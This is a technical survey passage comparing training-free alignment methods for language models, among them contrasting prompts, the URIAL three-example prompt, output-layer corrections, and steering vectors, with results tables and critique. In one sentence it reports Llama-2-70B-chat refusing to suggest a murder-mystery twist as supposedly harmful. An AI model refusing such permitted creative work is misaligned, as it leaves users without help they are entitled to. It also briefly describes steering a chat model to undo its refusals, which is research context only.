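All the models in the comparisons with PPO so far had been instruction-tuned. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) tried a related method, MCA, on two models that had not, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama-2-7B. They did not test Linear Alignment itself. MCA contrasts a prompt that encourages a quality with one that discourages it, and ignores tokens to which the model assigns low probability, to avoid promoting nonsense. It also relies on a trained reward model. To write the two prompts, Fu and colleagues sampled answers, scored them with the reward model, and asked a model such as GPT-4 for instructions that would produce the best and the worst of them.

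They trained PPO versions of both models for comparison and used reward models to score every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average of the two scores.

| Model and dataset | Base model | With contrasting prompts | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, HH-RLHF | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2, SafeRLHF | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.15 | 0.50 | 2.73 |
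| Llama-2-7B, SafeRLHF | 0.42 | 0.62 | 1.29 |

On Phi-2, contrasting prompts did slightly better than PPO, but PPO had improved Phi-2 only a little. On Llama-2-7B, PPO raised the HH-RLHF score by 2.58, while contrasting prompts raised it by 0.35. Reward overoptimisation may have inflated PPO's scores, so the true gap could be smaller. The gap is still far larger than any in the tests on instruction-tuned models. Contrasting prompts can only extend a shift that the model already makes in response to a prompt, and a base model has not been trained to respond to instructions of this kind.

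## URIAL: a prompt with three examples in place of fine-tuning

A prompt can guide a base model by example. If it contains several questions, each followed by a helpful answer, and then a new question, the model is likely to continue with another helpful answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) used it to build a three-example prompt called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"). Pan and colleagues cite URIAL for their claim that training-free methods can match fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues started from base models, so their results, unlike Linear Alignment's, do not depend on earlier instruction tuning.

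### The superficial alignment hypothesis

URIAL grew out of a hypothesis that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 example answers, with no preference training, and found that the resulting model, LIMA, compared surprisingly well with ChatGPT. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has already seen it should use with users.

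LIMA is indirect evidence for the hypothesis because it shows that alignment can need very little data, but a small dataset can still change a model a great deal. More directly, the hypothesis predicts that a tuned model will differ from its base model mainly in the words that set tone and layout, and that a prompt demonstrating the format will recover most of what tuning adds.

The hypothesis would be weakened if tuning gave a model abilities that no demonstration of format could bring out of the base model, such as solving problems it otherwise gets wrong. It would also be weakened if ability kept growing with more training examples long after the model had learned the format. One failed prompt is weaker evidence because a better prompt might have worked, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance what counts as format.

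### Comparing the two models token by token

Lin and colleagues tested the first prediction by comparing tuned models with their base models at every position in an answer. They had a tuned model such as Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

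| Base model's rank for the tuned model's token | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| First | 77.7% |
| Second or third | 14.5% |
| Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

They call the positions in the last row "shifted". Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only about 5% to 8% of positions were shifted. Many of the tokens at these positions were greetings, connecting words or parts of refusals, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. For example, when Llama-2-7B-chat named the Chihuahua as the smallest breed of dog, the base model also ranked that word first. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

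Some of the smaller differences hardly matter. In an answer about who created Superman, the tuned model described the two men as "American comic book artists and writers". The base model ranked "writers" first and "artists" third as the word to follow "comic book", and either would have been a good choice.

This is good evidence that the base model can continue a good answer, but weaker evidence that it would write one itself, because the tuned model had already chosen every earlier word. If the base model wrote its own answer and had a 77.7% chance of agreeing with the tuned model at each token, it would match the tuned model for ten tokens in a row only about 8% of the time. Its other answers might be just as good, but the comparison does not test them. Lin and colleagues do report that a base model can answer fluently after an opening as short as "Thank you for asking! The", which suggests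 that a little guidance at the start helps a lot.

The percentages also weight every token equally. Changing "Hello" to "Hi" counts as much as changing a digit in the answer to a sum, so a tuned model could be much more accurate than its base model while differing from it at very few positions.

### The prompt and its reported results

URIAL's prompt opens with a short set of rules, adapted from Llama-2-chat's standard instructions, that call for helpful, detailed, honest and safe answers. Three questions with example answers follow. The questions are how to torture a friend who stole money, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and what some common types of renewable energy are. The answer to the torture question is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests legal alternatives. The other two answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list with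 a short explanation of each item, and end with a summary and an offer of further help.

The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every request, so a server can process it once and store the result.

URIAL's prompt, like Linear Alignment's principle, gave the model some preference information as text. Lin and colleagues modelled the prompt's style on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and included the kinds of words they had identified in their token comparison.

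For their main test, they collected 800 ordinary prompts and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful prompts for safety. The table shows the average of the six scores.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question only | 2.90 | | 3.33 |
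| Three plain examples | 3.18 | | |
| Three examples retrieved for each question | 3.72 | | |
| URIAL | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| Developer's tuned model | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

URIAL beat the tuned version of two of the three models. Only the Llama-2 chat models had been trained with RLHF, since Mistral's developer had used supervised fine-tuning alone. The claim that URIAL matches RLHF therefore depends mainly on the Llama-2 70B result.

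The style of the examples mattered more than their relevance to the question. Lin and colleagues' retrieval method searched 800,000 question-and-answer pairs for the three closest to each new question, yet it scored well below URIAL's fixed examples. However, more than half of URIAL's lead came from the safety score, and URIAL's prompt includes both safety rules and an example refusal. On the other five qualities, its lead was about 0.3 points.

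Two details of the evaluation weaken the claim that URIAL surpasses RLHF. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 4.79, only 0.12 more than Llama-2-70B-chat, although it was a far stronger model. A difference of 0.07 therefore means little on this test. Lin and colleagues also asked people to compare answers to 100 of the prompts. The raters preferred URIAL's answer to Llama-2-70B-chat's 16.5% of the time and the chat model's 8.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. That lead of about eight prompts could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to treat the two as tied.

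The sample answers show that tuning can make a model's responses worse. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because doing so might promote something harmful, whereas the base model with URIAL offered ten twists. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrongly said that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL answered correctly. Lin and colleagues nonetheless expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may need training.

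### The re-test on MT-Bench

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to more models and a harder test, MT-Bench. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Each cell below lists the base model with URIAL first and the developer's tuned model second.

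| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
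| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The original result holds up for the models on which Lin and colleagues based their claim. On Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, URIAL leads slightly on the first turn and trails slightly on average. On every other model, it trails on both turns, often by a lot. Zhao and colleagues took most of URIAL's scores from the URIAL team's code repository, so a careless re-implementation cannot explain the gap.

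From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's first-turn score rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while URIAL's rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. If better pretraining produced most of the tuned model's improvement, URIAL's prompt brought out very little of it. Alternatively, Meta's fine-tuning may have improved, in which case URIAL matched Llama-2-70B-chat partly because that model was a weak baseline.

The results for GPT-4 suggest that the prompt is at least partly responsible. OpenAI gave Zhao and colleagues access to GPT-4's base model. With URIAL, it scored 5.98 on mathematics, against 3.60 for Llama-2-70B, but only 5.93 on the humanities, against 9.75 for Llama-2-70B. GPT-4's base model probably contains at least as much knowledge of the humanities as Llama-2-70B, so it is more likely that the prompt failed to bring that knowledge out. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples differ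 from one base model to another, and Lin and colleagues wrote theirs before most of these models came out. This counts against URIAL as a general substitute for tuning, but not against the hypothesis about where a model's knowledge comes from.

### Follow-up questions

URIAL does much worse on the second turn, when the user asks a follow-up question. With URIAL, GPT-4's base model scores 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, whereas the tuned GPT-4 scores about 9 on both. Lin and colleagues had shown that a model prompted with URIAL could hold a conversation about a cocktail recipe, but they did not measure how well it handled conversations in general.

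All of URIAL's examples end after one answer, so Zhao and colleagues tried adding examples with a follow-up question. They took question-answer pairs from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality examples written by GPT-4-Turbo, and had GPT-4o add a second question and answer to each. The table shows second-turn scores.

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 5.17 |
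| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL's examples extended to two turns | 5.68 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Developer's tuned model | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best of these prompts closed roughly half the gap between URIAL and the tuned model. Small details of layout affected the result. Zhao and colleagues obtained the fourth-row scores with a line of text between the one-turn and two-turn examples. Without that line, the scores were 5.88 and 6.43. Using six two-turn examples instead of three did not improve the scores further. A base model can therefore learn to handle follow-ups from the prompt, but someone has to notice the weakness and write examples for it.

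### How much the examples contribute

Part of URIAL's success comes from how it picks each token. It sets the temperature, which controls how random this choice is, to zero, so the software always picks the most likely token. It also uses a repetition penalty, which makes tokens the model has already used less likely. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench. URIAL's prompt raised this only to 7.00, while the tuned model scored 8.06.

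A base model gives some probability to tokens that would send an answer off course. If those tokens had a combined probability of 1% at each position, a randomly sampled 300-token answer would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Always taking the top token avoids most of this risk. Zhao and colleagues found that the tuned model did about equally well at every setting they tried, which suggests that fine-tuning removes much of the risk by making such tokens less likely.

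The prompt gave larger gains in other tests. In their own test, Lin and colleagues also used a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty for the base models, and the full prompt raised Llama-2-7B's score from 2.90 to 4.33 out of 5. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4-Turbo's, and the score is corrected for length. Mistral-7B-v0.2 won about 3% of these comparisons without examples and about 8% with URIAL. The gain from the prompt therefore depends on the base model and the test, and a fair comparison must use the same decoding settings with and without the prompt.

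Zhao and colleagues also analyzed the parts of the examples to see what the model learned from them. These are first-turn MT-Bench scores with URIAL's three examples.

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers from an unrelated category | 4.13 | 3.73 |
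| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Showing the model only the answers works almost as well as showing it the full examples, which supports the idea that the model mainly picks up a style. The questions matter more when there are more examples. With six examples, removing the questions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 7.81 to 6.98. Pairing questions with answers on unrelated topics makes the results much worse, presumably because the model learns that an answer need not fit its question.

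URIAL does not help instruction-tuned models. Its prompt lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's score from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. The examples seem to interfere with the format a tuned model already has.

### More examples, and fine-tuning on the same ones

Newer models accept much longer prompts, so a developer can include far more than three examples. Researchers call this many-shot in-context learning, and on tasks such as translation and classification, scores often keep rising with more examples. Zhao and colleagues tested up to 50 SkillMix examples on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 on Llama-3.1-8B. First-turn scores rose, then levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, below those of the tuned models. Second-turn scores fell as the number of one-turn examples grew, eventually below those of the unprompted base models.

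Choosing the examples carefully helped more than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the one that gave the best MT-Bench score, and repeated the search for a fifth and sixth. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. Because they chose the examples by their MT-Bench scores, part of the gain may not carry over to other questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same six examples raised the win rate only from 7.3% to 8.2%. This kind of search relies on a judge's feedback, so it is a simple form of prompt learning.

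The developers' tuned models were trained on far more data than any prompt contained, so they are a demanding baseline. Zhao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the two base models on SkillMix to compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods had almost identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher with more. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompt. A developer with a few dozen good examples therefore loses little by putting them in the prompt, at least for single questions.

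Fine-tuning improved scores on second-turn follow-ups even though every training example had only one turn, while putting the same examples in a prompt lowered those scores. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a prompted model copies the examples too closely, whereas a fine-tuned model generalises beyond them. Both methods did much worse with examples from an older, lower-quality collection.

This fine-tuning used no preference data, so the experiment compares prompting with SFT and does not directly test RLHF. It gives some support to the idea behind LIMA, because the base models came close to the developers' tuned models after fine-tuning on all 4,000 SkillMix examples. This suggests that a modest amount of data is enough for chat of this kind. But the improvement came from changing the weights, and a longer prompt did not reproduce it.

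### Separating format from ability

We cannot tell from scores like these how much of alignment is format, because a better format can itself lead to more correct answers. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a definition that makes the question measurable. A language model's layers turn the text so far into an internal state h, which is a list of numbers. A final matrix W then converts h into logits, Wh. The paper calls knowledge "superficial" if a change to W alone can capture it.

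To measure it, they froze every other part of a base model and trained a correction ΔW to bring the probabilities from (W + ΔW)h as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the tuned model's. The corrected model can choose different words, but it processes any given text internally just as the base model does. If the tuned model can do something the corrected model cannot, that ability must depend on changes deeper in the network.

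The table compares this correction with URIAL and LIMA-style fine-tuning. For each model, the mathematics column gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K. The truthfulness column gives the percentage of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Version | Llama-2-7B, maths | Llama-2-7B, truth | Llama-2-13B, maths | Llama-2-13B, truth | Mistral-7B-v0.3, maths | Mistral-7B-v0.3, truth |
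|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 34 | 6.6 | 23 | 22.4 | 33 |
| URIAL | 4.9 | 41 | 17.7 | 50 | 23.5 | 45 |
| LIMA | 5.8 | 42 | 11.4 | 51 | 1.4 | 28 |
| Corrected output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 22.6 | 55 | 27.7 | 64 |
| Developer's tuned model | 23.0 | 68 | 32.4 | 71 | 44.0 | 75 |

On the Llama-2 models, the correction recovered on average 58% of the gain from tuning in mathematics, about 80% of the gain in truthfulness, and all of the gain on toxic and plainly harmful prompts. On Mistral, it recovered only a quarter of the gain in mathematics. Much of alignment is therefore superficial in this sense, but a substantial part of the gain in reasoning is not.

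One of the sample problems asks for the total price of three kinds of pastry. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. The corrected model worked step by step, as the tuned model did, and found the right cost for each kind ($204, $160 and $330). It then gave the total as $894, while the tuned model correctly gave $694. The token comparison would have counted that error as a single digit. Learning the format was enough for the model to find the three costs, but not to add them correctly.

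The hypothesis is thus right that the base model already has much of the ability it needs and that a change of style can bring it out, but wrong if it means that tuning adds nothing else. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain from tuning to reasoning and to combining information from different parts of a text, though they acknowledge that they do not fully understand it.

The correction has two advantages that URIAL lacks, so it is not simply a better version of URIAL. It contains over 100 million trained weights in Llama-2-7B, and Chen and colleagues trained it to imitate a tuned model on questions from the same datasets they used for testing. A prompt could in principle achieve more than the correction, because it changes the model's internal state at every layer. But URIAL recovered only about 6% of the gain in mathematics on Llama-2-7B and 5% on Mistral, compared with 43%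 on Llama-2-13B.

### Newer base models

Chen and colleagues also tried a model with three billion weights from Alibaba's newer Qwen family. URIAL did not work on it at all, because the model often ended its answer immediately. But the untuned model already solved 63.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 72.3% for the tuned version, so tuning added much less than it did for Llama-2.

One possible reason is that newer base models have already seen a lot of chat. Web text gathered since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may contain conversations with chatbots, and developers may deliberately include question-and-answer data in pretraining. This could help explain why Mistral-7B-v0.2 does so well on MT-Bench without any examples, though neither Zhao's nor Chen's experiments test the idea.

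If a base model was pretrained on many answers from RLHF-trained chatbots, it has learned something from preference data, even if its developer never tuned it. If a recent base model matched its tuned version with only a prompt, that result would then be weaker evidence for training-free alignment than the same result from a model pretrained before such text became common.

### Turning the prompt into weights

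A developer can make a prompt's effect permanent through context distillation. The developer records the next-token probabilities the model gives with the prompt, then trains the same model to give those probabilities without it. If c is the prompt and x is the user's question, the training reduces the KL divergence between π(y|c, x), which stays fixed, and π(y|x).

The result is no longer training-free, but it needs no new preference data and frees the space that the prompt took up in each request. Because the model is trained to match the prompted model, it should do about as well and no better. Lin and colleagues note that Anthropic used the technique in 2022 with a prompt of 14 examples, about 7,000 tokens long. Anthropic used it as one part of its RLHF training, not as a replacement for RLHF.

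## Steering vectors: adding a direction to the model's activations

A prompt changes a model's answer by changing its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. A language model has a few dozen layers, and each one updates a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Steering changes the activations directly by adding a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, at one or more layers. Unlike Linear Alignment, which changes only the logits, steering acts early enough for the remaining layers to process its effect.

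### The difference between two averages

The simplest recipe starts with texts that show a trait and texts that lack it. The developer runs the model on both sets and records the activations h at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the averages:

w = (average of h with the trait) − (average of h without it)

During generation, the software replaces h with h + α · w at that layer for every token. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α suppresses the trait.

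Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Two polite texts give (5, 3) and (7, 5), which average (6, 4). Two curt ones give (1, 0) and (3, 2), which average (2, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which developers usually divide by its length, 5, to get w = (0.8, 0.6). If the activation is (2, 2) while the model is writing an answer, α = 5 moves it to (6, 5), close to the polite examples. But α = 10 moves it to (10, 8), further out than any text in the sample, where the later layers may behave unpredictably.

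The vector also captures any other difference between the two sets. If the polite texts were also longer and the second number tracked length, steering towards politeness would make answers longer too.

Steering is one-step inference in the strict sense because the only extra computation is an addition, whereas Linear Alignment needs a second run of the model and URIAL needs a longer prompt. However, like most methods that act during decoding, steering needs access to the model's internals. Someone also has to supply the examples, and if the trait is "a good answer", the sets of good and bad answers amount to a small collection of preference data.

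### AlignEZ: steering a base model with its own answers

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?*, tried to avoid even that by having a base model write both sets. For each question, their method, AlignEZ, prompts the model to describe the answer a helpful assistant should give and the answer a "malicious and useless" one should give. The model then answers the question twice, once to fit each description. Base models often ignore such instructions, so Adila and colleagues expected the pairs to be noisy.

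AlignEZ finds a helpful direction with singular value decomposition instead of subtracting averages. The helpful direction is the one that accounts for most of the helpful answers' activations. To find a harmful direction, AlignEZ trains a linear classifier to put the two answers in each pair in opposite classes, without labels for which is which. The classifier is a trained component, but it is tiny and uses no human preferences. At each selected layer, AlignEZ then removes the part of the activation along the harmful direction and doubles the part along the helpful one.

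AlignEZ doubles an activation's component along the helpful direction, which raises a component of 2 to 4 but lowers a component of −2 to −4, whereas simple addition would raise both. In their published formula, Adila and colleagues also do not subtract the average activation before they look for the helpful direction, so the direction probably includes much that helpful and unhelpful answers share.

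They tested three base models on six sets of everyday questions and had GPT-4 compare answers on helpfulness, factuality, clarity, depth and engagement. Their main claim is that AlignEZ closes 31.6% of the gap between base and tuned models. This figure is the average ratio of AlignEZ's lead over the base model (wins minus losses) to the tuned model's lead. The ratio means little when the tuned model barely beats the base model. The table gives the leads themselves, averaged over the six sets of questions.

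| Base model | AlignEZ's lead, in points | Tuned model's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.9 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 2.5 |

In three of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the tuned model did worse than the base model, so there was no gap to close. The published results average 31.6% only if two of these count as 100% and the third as zero. Without these three combinations, the average is about 25%.

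The RLHF-trained Llama-2-7B-chat is the only tuned model with a clear lead, and AlignEZ recovered about a seventh of it. The recovered share ranged from a third on Self-Instruct questions to slightly below zero on Vicuna questions. AlignEZ recovered 20% of the gain in helpfulness and 23% in factuality, but only 9% in depth and 6% in engagement. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's seven-point lead is suspiciously small, since it scored far higher on MT-Bench than its base model did with URIAL. GPT-4's evaluation may have missed much of what tuning added.

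Adila and colleagues took their questions from the test Lin and colleagues built for URIAL. On the full test, which also covers safety, URIAL recovered about 90% of the difference in score between Llama-2-7B and its chat version. The measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that URIAL's three good examples improve a base model far more than AlignEZ's edits do. AlignEZ can add a little to other methods. Combined with URIAL, it led URIAL alone by 6.6 points for Llama-3-8B on one question set. It also led a Mistral model trained with DPO, by 3.0 points when DPO used 1% of a preference dataset and by 0.9 when it used 25%. Adila and colleagues did not test refusals, and say AlignEZ would need changes to handle them.

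### AxBench: steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts

AlignEZ may have failed because its self-written examples were poor, so a fairer test of steering would use clean examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran such a test on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, both already instruction-tuned. Each method had to make the model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions.

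Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each layer they tested. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. The steering methods used these examples to find a direction, and the fine-tuning methods trained on the answers that included the concept. For the prompting baseline, which used no examples, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and Wu and colleagues put it before the user's request.

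A judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for responding to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0. For the steering methods, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five requests per concept, then evaluated the best one on five other requests. The table averages the two layers tested in each model.

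| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Direction trained to detect the concept | 0.09 | 0.10 |

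A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. These features did worse as steering vectors than the simple difference between average activations, although developers had hoped to use them ready-made.

Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning and then steering. ReFT-r1 came fairly close to fine-tuning, but it learns its direction by training on example answers, so its result is little evidence that the simplest recipe works. The larger model followed the prompts much better than the smaller one, while steering with the difference between averages worked equally badly on both.

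A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept and still be poor for producing it. Wu and colleagues also used each direction to detect whether a text contained its concept. Despite its low score for steering, the difference between averages ranked a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time, slightly better than asking a language model.

AxBench does not compare steering with RLHF. Its fine-tuning baselines learn to imitate example answers, and every method starts from a model that has already been tuned. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the prompting baseline can seem unfair, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the question is how well steering works in general, but prompting is the obvious alternative for a developer who has a tuned model.

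The concepts are also narrower than the aims of alignment. Wu and colleagues took them from labels for autoencoder features and admit that the labels skew towards particular words rather than abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Success at making a model mention a bridge is weak evidence about making it honest, which may be easier or harder.

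*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that how well steering works depends heavily on the type of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, against 87.9 for prompting Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, it scored 51.4, against 89.1. The paper's explanation is that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge that the context has not triggered. This suggests that steering is more promising for traits such as politeness than for anything that depends on facts.

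### Whether newer methods have changed the ranking

By 2026, several groups had narrowed the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen chose autoencoder features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. On AxBench, their features performed almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained steering modules to reproduce a successful prompt's effect on the activations. They report that the best modules compare favourably with prompting on AxBench.

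A method can score well on AxBench and still damage the model in other ways, because the benchmark measures only whether an answer expresses the concept, is relevant and reads fluently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety, bias and truthfulness. The study compared 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning and Heyman and Vandeputte's modules, on the same two Gemma models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of each adjustable method to compare side effects at similar levels of success.

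No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also doing more damage overall. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer version raised the concept score by 1.30 out of a possible 2 points, but lowered the other measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish prompts, steering often still worked, but the answers became less relevant and less fluent.

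Some trained forms of steering therefore now beat prompting at expressing the concept, but prompting still offers the better balance. Trained interventions also tended to have better trade-offs than untrained ones, so the evidence for steering is weakest for the methods closest to training-free. Steering's practical advantage is that a developer can adjust α continuously, which is hard to do with a written instruction.

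### Why strong steering costs ability

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that answers became less relevant to the request as α increased, whichever steering method they used. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation. It defines a behaviour score B as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so B runs from −1 to 1. It defines helpfulness as the probability P of a correct answer to an unrelated question.

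Their first theorem gives a minimum for the behaviour score at strength r:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh(B₀))

B₀ is the score without steering, λ converts r into a change at the last layer, and Δ measures how cleanly that change separates aligned from misaligned answers. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of answer at the last layer, and that the steering vector points across that boundary for the given question.

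Their second theorem gives a maximum for helpfulness. Without two constants that loosen the bound, it is

P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + c²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, and c sets how quickly ability declines. This theorem assumes that steering randomly shifts the logits of the likely answers to an unrelated question. The full version holds only with high probability.

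The square arises because random shifts in the logits do not cancel once the model turns them into probabilities. Suppose two wrong answers each have a weight of 1 before the weights are scaled to add up to one. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 changes the weights to 1.105 and 0.905, a total of 2.01. Shifts of 1 in each direction give 2.72 and 0.37, a total of 3.09. Making the shifts ten times larger therefore adds about a hundred times as much extra weight to the wrong answers, which lowers the probability of the correct one.

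The table shows the results of both formulas for a model that starts with B₀ = −0.5 and P₀ = 0.8. It uses Δλ = 1 and c = 0.5, which both lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their experiments.

| Strength r | Minimum behaviour score | Maximum helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

Small amounts of steering therefore improve behaviour with little loss of helpfulness, because behaviour improves roughly in proportion to r while helpfulness falls with its square. Beyond a strength of about 2.5, further steering barely improves behaviour and greatly reduces helpfulness. The trade-off is worse for a model that starts out almost entirely misaligned. If B₀ were −0.99, a strength of 1 would raise the minimum only to −0.93.

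Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the RLHF-trained chat model in the opposite direction. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the behaviour in every case, with a moderate loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Performance on programming problems also peaked near zero steering strength and fell on either side. The curves had the predicted shapes, but the constants fit less well. The Δλ values that matched the behaviour curves were 0.5 to 3, whereas direct measurements of the activations gave 0.1 to 0.4.

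Wolf and colleagues' strongest theoretical claim is the most open to doubt. They say that a large enough steering vector can guarantee an aligned response to any adversarial attack. This follows only if the vector still separates good answers from bad ones on the attacker's prompt, which an attacker would try to prevent. The theory's assumption of random shifts can also fail, in either direction. For example, a vector for honesty might well help with factual questions, because the two are related.

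In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) developed a different theory and checked it on eleven language models. They found that some effects of steering rise and then fall as the strength increases. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern at earlier layers, where strong steering eventually made the concept itself less apparent. Wolf's first theorem has no such turning point, so its assumptions probably don't hold at high strengths.

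*Angular Steering* (2025) suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from adding a vector. It instead rotates the activation towards a target direction, which largely preserved accuracy on standard tests, though some angles consistently lowered it. Rotation does not remove the problem altogether. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including one that uses rotation, and found none with a better balance than prompting.

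Wolf and colleagues think fine-tuning has an advantage over steering because it makes many small changes and can optimise for several behaviours at once, so it need not disturb unrelated abilities at random. RLHF has drawbacks too, as the reading scores in the Linear Alignment experiments showed, but its training can include examples of the abilities a developer wants to keep.

### Behaviour that depends on context

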